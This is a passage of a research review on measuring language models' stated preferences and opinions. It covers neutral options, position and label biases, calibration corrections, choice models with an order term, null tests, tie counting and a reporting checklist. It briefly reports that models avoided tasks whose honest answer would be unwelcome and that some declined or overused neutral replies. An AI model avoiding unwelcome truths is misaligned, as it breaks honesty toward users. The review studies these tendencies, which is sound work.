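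How often the models declined to choose depended on the test. They took the neutral option 80.5% to 99.7% of the time on BBQ, which asks who did something in an ambiguous story, but 0.4% to 19.6% of the time on StereoSet, which asks which of two sentences describes a more unusual situation. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' figures, offering the option changed the gap by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test, although they report that it rarely changed the gap by more than 5 points. Fifteen of the 23 were on BBQ and on DiscrimEvalGen, which asks who should receive some benefit. On the other three tests, the gap changed by less than 5 points in 22 of 30 combinations. Similarly, the split between the two sides hardly changed in Schuman and Presser's surveys.

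On BBQ, the gap shrank in nine of the ten models, but part of the decrease comes from the scoring and not from fairer answers. If every answer to a question in one order is neutral, the metric counts the question as an even split. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama was neutral 99.5% of the time, and its gap fell from 24.2 to 8.2 points. With 25 answers per prompt, at most about one prompt in eight can have contained a non-neutral answer, so the gap could not have exceeded roughly 12.5 points. A gap of 8.2 points therefore means that the few non-neutral answers leaned more to one side than the forced ones had. This supports Marcuzzi and colleagues' main conclusion that how often a model declines to choose is a poor measure of its bias.

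Preferring not to answer is also different from having no preference. A person who declines to say which of two applicants to hire may have a firm view, so these results do not directly contradict those of Khan and colleagues.

Other models rarely give a neutral reply. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide which patient should receive a donated kidney, and compared their decisions with people's. The models expressed indecision less often than people, and rarely did so even when they could choose to flip a coin. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples often brought the models' rate of indecision closer to people's.

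GPT-4o always answered "No preference" when asked to choose between nationalities, while models were decisive about which patient should receive a kidney. These results need not conflict. The patients differed in attributes that could justify a choice, whereas the two people in Khan and colleagues' prompt differed only by country, which developers probably train models to disregard. Nobody has tested this explanation by asking the same model both kinds of question.

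### Questions on which a neutral reply is right or wrong

There is no answer key for a model's preferences, so researchers cannot check whether a neutral reply is accurate. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by asking models about people's preferences instead of their own. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120B problems such as pairing members of two groups so that no two people would both rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. Some of these problems have no solution under the stricter versions of this condition.

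When the models had to select a solution from a list, none of them chose "none of the above" if the list contained a valid solution. When every listed solution was invalid, they did not choose it often enough, though they made more wrong choices on these problems when the option was removed. A model may therefore pick a listed option over "none of the above" even when it has no good reason to pick any of them.

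In other tasks, the same models overused the neutral reply. When they had to construct a solution and could report that none existed, they became better at recognizing impossible problems but also declared solvable ones impossible. Hosseini and colleagues also asked the models whether a person preferred one item to another, given a partial list of that person's comparisons that often didn't settle the question. When "not enough information" was an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized more of the unsettled cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to choose that reply even when the list did settle it.

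These were reasoning problems, and a model's own preferences may work differently. But if models misjudge when a neutral reply is correct on problems with provable answers, there is little reason to trust their neutral replies more when no answer can be proved.

### What else a neutral reply can mean

People choose "don't know" for several reasons besides a lack of knowledge. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* lists five from earlier research: being torn, being neutral, not understanding the question, being unsure what the points on the scale mean, and satisficing. There is at least one more reason for language models, because developers can train them to deny having preferences.

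In the preliminary tests for *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), most of the commercial models declined the preference tasks, up to 80–100% of the time. The researchers attribute this to training against introspective or emotional statements, and they continued with models that lacked such training. They also suggest that open models can learn to decline from training text that other models wrote. A trained denial would be the same whatever the options were, so it gives no information about how the model values them. GPT-4o's replies about nationality could reflect either equal valuation or a trained refusal to rank people, since both predict the same answers.

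Training a model to deny a preference need not remove the preference, so its choices in other settings can help to show whether it has one. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between stated neutrality and choice in models that play a described user. They told a model that the user either liked or disliked risk and had no consistent preference between bright and muted colors, then asked it to pick a bright orange or a gray phone case for that user. A neutral user need not choose each color half the time, but the choice should not depend on the user's attitude to risk.

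In the five open-weight models, switching the attitude to risk changed the probabilities by more than 15 points in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test scenarios, which covered two such pairs of attributes. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference instead, this happened in at most 3.6% of scenarios. The models accurately reported that the user had no color preference, but their choices still followed a pattern that did not fit that report. Because the preferences were those of a fictional user, the result does not show that a model's reports about itself are equally unreliable.

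Marcuzzi and colleagues found the same mismatch when models described their own choices as random. They took answers whose wording suggested a random pick and checked whether the model chose the same option after the order was reversed. Random picks would match half the time, but on StereoSet the ten models matched between 58.6% and 81.8% of the time. Searching for words is a crude way to find such claims, but a clear gap also remained in most cases when the models were told to answer at random.

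Models that must act on their choices can have stable preferences as well. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform their choice. The models preferred shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The models had no neutral option, so the experiment does not show how many of these preferences they would have denied.

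A neutral reply can also be a reasonable response to a question that lacks detail. A thoughtful person might say "it depends" when asked whether privacy should generally take priority over truthfulness, yet have firm views about particular cases. If models answer "it depends" for this reason, they should do so less often when a dilemma supplies the details. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models fit this prediction, since they gave neutral replies to at least 48.2% of the abstract questions but mostly committed to an action in the dilemmas. The 8-billion-parameter Mistral 3 models do not, because they stayed neutral in the dilemmas too. Mahajan and colleagues offered "equal" and "it depends" as separate replies, which helps to distinguish a tie from an incomplete question, but combined them when calculating neutral rates.

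The neutral option's position and label may also attract answers. Mahajan and colleagues always labeled their two neutral options "C" and "D", Marcuzzi and colleagues always put theirs last, and Khan and colleagues always gave theirs the number 3. All three studies swapped the two substantive options, but this doesn't cancel a bias toward the neutral one. Such a bias is plausible, because Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine of their models favored the last answer on a survey scale. Mahajan and colleagues used nearly deterministic settings to keep random variation out of the rankings, but these wouldn't remove a bias toward "D" that recurs on every question. The number of neutral options also matters, because a model that answers at random when two of the four options are neutral is neutral 50% of the time, slightly more often than the least neutral of the 24 models.

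## How can one ask so that the answer reflects the content?

The most dependable method is to ask each question in several layouts, keep the results for each layout separate, and estimate the model's stance and the format effects together. Methods that need fewer queries measure the bias once and subtract it from every later answer, which works only if the bias is similar across questions. Either way, researchers also need to check that the model shows no preferences where none can exist and still shows them where they should exist.

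### Corrections that need few extra queries

Randomizing the option order for every question corrects for position effects without extra queries. Over several hundred questions, each kind of content comes first about equally often, so position effects mostly cancel in the average, though not in any single answer. If a model always picks the first option, random order turns its bias into noise, and a researcher who doesn't record the order can no longer detect the bias.

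*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of measuring a model's bias on an input without content. GPT-3 was given one negative and one positive film review with their labels, followed by "N/A" in place of the next review. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct for this bias, the method divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input, then rescales the results to sum to one. A real review that GPT-3 rates 70% "Positive" then counts as 59%. The paper averaged three content-free inputs, so the correction needs only three extra queries per prompt layout, however many questions follow. It raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

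Later tests gave mixed results. *RBCorr* applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and an even spread over the labels, which was the correct distribution. On yes-no arithmetic questions, the correction reduced the bias from 0.203 to 0.021 and raised accuracy from 74.2% to 86.0%. On four-option humanities questions, it raised the bias from 0.125 to 0.534 and lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 42.5%. It increased the bias on all four groups of lettered questions, though much less in the instruction-tuned version of the model.

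One problem is that "N/A" can carry content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that when a model has to judge whether a sentence answers a question, replacing both with "N/A" pushes it toward "yes", apparently because the two match. *LAMPO* (2024) adds that a model may be right to give an empty input a neutral label. Both problems are likely in opinion surveys. "Nothing" and "No opinion" are sensible replies to an empty question, so dividing by their probability could make a model look more opinionated than it is.

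*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces the empty input "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. *Batch Calibration* instead averages each label's log-probability over a batch of real questions and subtracts that average. *RBCorr* does the same with about 100 questions, chosen so that each label is correct equally often. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so a researcher would have to shuffle the options instead. If "A" always means "strongly agree", the average for "A" reflects both the model's opinions and its label bias, so subtracting it removes both.

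Zheng and colleagues, who showed how much a model's exam score depends on the letter of the correct answer, also proposed a correction called PriDe. The researcher takes a small sample of questions, asks each one several times so that every option text appears beside every letter, and averages each letter's log-probability. Any remaining difference between the letters is bias. For example, the model discussed earlier chooses X 90% of the time when X comes first, as "A", and 30% when X comes second, as "B". The letter "A" therefore gets 90% in one order and 70% in the other, while "B" gets 10% and 30%. Averaging the logarithms gives a bias of 82% to 18% in favor of "A". The researcher then asks each remaining question only once and divides the letters' probabilities by the estimated bias. For 1,000 four-option questions and a sample of 50, this takes 1,150 queries, compared with 4,000 for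 asking every question in four orders.

Reusing a correction saves work only if the bias is stable. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of such methods, reports that PriDe works across subject areas. *RBCorr* found that its own correction transferred much less well. It counted a transfer as successful if the reused correction achieved at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy that a newly estimated one gave. Transfer succeeded in 22% of cases when the correction came from another set of questions, and in 10% when it came from another model of the same family or another prompt format. On average, corrections from another model or prompt format made the bias slightly worse. These methods also need token probabilities, which commercial providers often hide, and editing the network's internals requires the weights as well.

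### Asking in several orders

Asking a question with its k options in every order takes k! queries, which is more than 3.6 million for ten options. Rotating the options takes only k queries. The researcher moves the first option to the end each time, so every option appears once in each place and once beside each letter. To separate the effect of the letter from that of the place, the researcher must also change which letter labels each place.

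Rotating the options W, X, Y and Z leaves X directly after W in three of the four orders. If a model judges each option against the one before it, the result for X depends on W. For an even number of options, a balanced Latin square solves this with the same number of orders. With four options, the orders WXZY, XYWZ, YZXW and ZWYX put each option in each position once and directly after every other option once.

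Rating scales allow only two sensible orders, forward and reversed, and the middle option has the same place in both.

For two options, some researchers keep an answer only if it stays the same after the swap. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ask a model in both orders which of two candidate solutions is better, keep the preference if the answers agree, and otherwise choose at random. In the example with 90% and 30%, the model picks X both times in 27% of cases, picks Y both times in 7%, and contradicts itself in 66%. Splitting the contradictions evenly gives X 60%, the same as the plain average. Discarding them gives X 27 out of 34, or 79%, so discarding contradictory answers can make a mild preference look fairly strong.

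### A choice model with a term for order

A model of the choice that includes the order gives a third figure, 66%. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use one for language models that judge which of two chatbot replies is better. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a random utility model in which the log-odds of choosing X over Y equal the difference between their scores. They then add a position term b:

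log-odds of X when listed first = (score of X − score of Y) + b

log-odds of X when listed second = (score of X − score of Y) − b

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 2.20 for 90% and −0.85 for 30%. Half their sum is the stance, 0.67, because the position effect b cancels. Half their difference is b, 1.52, because the scores cancel. Converting the stance back into a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.67)), or 66%.

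Cai and colleagues prove that when there is a position effect, plain averaging shrinks any preference toward 50% but never changes which option is ahead. In the table, the stance stays at 0.67 while b varies.

| Position effect b | Chooses X when first | Chooses X when second | Plain average | Choice model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 1 | 84% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.52 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 66% |
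| 3 | 98% | 9% | 53% | 66% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 1.3% | 50.5% | 66% |

In the last row, the plain average looks like indifference, although the stance is as strong as in the first row.

Averaging the two orders first and fitting scores afterward, as in *Utility Engineering*, also distorts the scores. Suppose X is one unit above Y on the log-odds scale and Y is one unit above Z. With b at 1.52, both gaps shrink to 0.61 after averaging, but the gap between X and Z becomes 1.35 instead of 1.23, the sum of the two smaller gaps before rounding. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three gaps. The error is small when b is small, and fitting the two orders separately with a position term avoids it.

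A researcher doesn't have to ask about every pair in both orders. Suppose X comes before Y in one question, Y before Z in the next, and Z before X in a third. When the log-odds of choosing the first option are added across the three questions, the score differences cancel and leave 3b, where b is the bias toward the first option. The method fails if one kind of option always comes first. For example, if "keep things as they are" always precedes the alternative, the researcher can't distinguish a preference for the status quo from a preference for the first option.

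The model's main weakness is that it assigns each language model a single b. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models and found position effects that varied in both size and direction, so researchers have to estimate b for each one. When they simulated an effect that also varied at random from pair to pair, agreement between the estimated and true rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, however, the effect varied systematically. The models mostly chose the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. A single b could average these opposite effects to nearly zero, but estimating b separately for attractive and unattractive options would reveal them.

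Log-odds are also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model chooses X in all ten answers, the log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each side, but the estimate then depends on the number of answers. If the model chooses X in 10 out of 10 answers in one order and 3 out of 10 in the other, the estimate for X is 76%. The same shares with 50 answers in each order give 87%. Exact token probabilities avoid this problem where they are available.

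### Options that should tie

A null test gives a model two equally good options and measures how often it still picks one over the other. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) names this effect after the small current that light sensors produce even in the dark. The models in the study compared two responses to a task and could answer "tie". One test used 40 pairs of identical texts. Another used 60 pairs of differently worded responses that met the same checklist of requirements, with each pair shown in both orders.

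| Model | Preferences between identical texts | Answers with a preference, equally good responses | Same response preferred in both orders | Same slot preferred in both orders | Preference in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 40 | 100% | 2 pairs | 58 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 of 40 | 99% | 27 pairs | 32 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 of 40 | 26% | 0 pairs | 5 pairs | 21 pairs |

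All three models passed the test with identical texts, but two of them almost never reported a tie between different responses of equal quality. Llama's false preferences came almost entirely from position, while Qwen 2.5 14B often chose the same response in both orders. Counterbalancing the order would remove most of Llama's false preferences but not the 27 cases in which Qwen chose the same response both times, which may reflect a bias toward some wording that the checklist did not cover.

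Llama 3.1 8B also reported a preference in all 80 comparisons between two empty or blank texts. A model can therefore behave quite differently on blank input than on ordinary text, which is another reason to be careful with corrections measured on an empty question.

A model could pass every null test by always answering "tie", so null tests need to be paired with tests in which one option is clearly better. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 32B a stricter instruction, its rate of false preferences between equally good responses fell from 26% to zero. But when two responses differed by one requirement, it recognized the better one only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and mostly answered "tie" otherwise. Khan and colleagues' test of GPT-4o on nationalities did not include a case in which one option was clearly better.

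Nobody can certify that a model values two different outcomes equally, so only identical options are a sure null test. Buchanan and Foster's identical portfolios provide one for a model that must choose. Subtracting the pull toward the first option measured there from other answers would be a mistake, at least for Qwen 3 14B. Its pull was more than 7 in log-odds on identical portfolios but 1.38 on portfolios that differed. Subtracting 7 would leave a pull of about 5.6 toward the second option, enough to give it over 99% of the choices between two equally valuable portfolios.

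### What a tie is worth

When a model may report a tie, the researcher has to decide how to count it. Suppose a model compares each of two outcomes, X and Y, with the same reference outcome 100 times. X wins 30 times, loses 10 and ties 60. Y wins 59 times, loses 31 and ties 10.

| Treatment of ties | X's share | Y's share | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 75% | 66% | X |
| Half a win each | 60% | 64% | Y |
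| Threshold model | 66% | 64% | X |

Dropping ties makes X look like a strong favorite based on 40 comparisons. Counting a tie as half a win pulls X toward 50%, because X ties so often. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply, uses an equivalent rule. It counts a tie as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote as two wins or two losses, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

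Threshold models instead assume that the respondent reports a tie when the perceived difference is too small. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two models, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, in which ties become more likely as the scores get closer. Rao and Kupper's version replaces the position term b with a threshold. X wins outright 30% of the time and wins or ties 90% of the time, so the arithmetic is the same as in the example with two orders, and the answer is again 66%. The table gives each comparison its own threshold, whereas the usual version assumes one for all.

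Whether ties are dropped or counted as half votes matters most for close comparisons. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analyzed pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. The median share of ties was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs within 10 points of an even split. For a pair near the close end of the range, counting ties as half votes instead of dropping them reduced the margin over 50% from 13.3 points to 10.5 and raised the number of votes needed to detect the difference reliably from 186 to 300. Cai and colleagues, however, reached the same qualitative conclusions with either rule after excluding a model that reported ties more than half the time.

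Separate ratings avoid position effects between options but can produce ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored the two chatbot replies in each pair separately from 0 to 100. Because it used only about 20 different scores, 60% of the pairs tied. When it compared the replies directly, 4% tied. Where the separate scores tied but the reference ratings favored one reply, GPT-5 picked that reply in 78.5% of direct comparisons. A model that rates two options equally may therefore still favor one when it compares them directly.

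### Biases that remain

None of these corrections removes a pull toward the middle of a scale, nor do they remove a tendency to agree unless the researcher also reverses the wording of the statements. Null tests with identical options don't detect a trained reply such as "I have no preference". Corrections that assume one constant bias don't remove position effects that change direction with the content, and a very strong position effect can make the model's stance impossible to recover even with both orders. Averaging over layouts also doesn't show how the model interprets the question, such as whether it takes saving one group to imply that the other dies.

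### A checklist

A report of a model's opinion should give the following details, and a reader should be wary of the result when they are missing.

- The full prompt, with the labels, the instruction for the reply and any neutral option, and the model version and date.
- The method of recording answers (token probabilities, sampled letters or free text) and the share of replies that fit none of the options.
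- The result in each order, not only the average. Hasan and colleagues report the worse of a model's accuracies on questions where "yes" is right and where "no" is right, and only 9 of their 29 models beat chance by this measure. For an opinion, the equivalent is the share in the less favorable order, which is 30% in the example.
- The size of the position effect, and whether it has the same direction on different kinds of question.
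- The scores that the same test would give to a respondent that answers at random, always picks the first option or always picks the midpoint.
- The results of a null test and of a question with an obvious answer. Even no false preferences in 102 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.
- The number of ties, the rule for counting them, and whether another rule changes the ranking.
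- The number of answers. By Lee's rule of thumb, distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes about 1,050 independent answers.
- The result of asking in at least one other way, such as with reversed wording, or in free text that a second model classifies.
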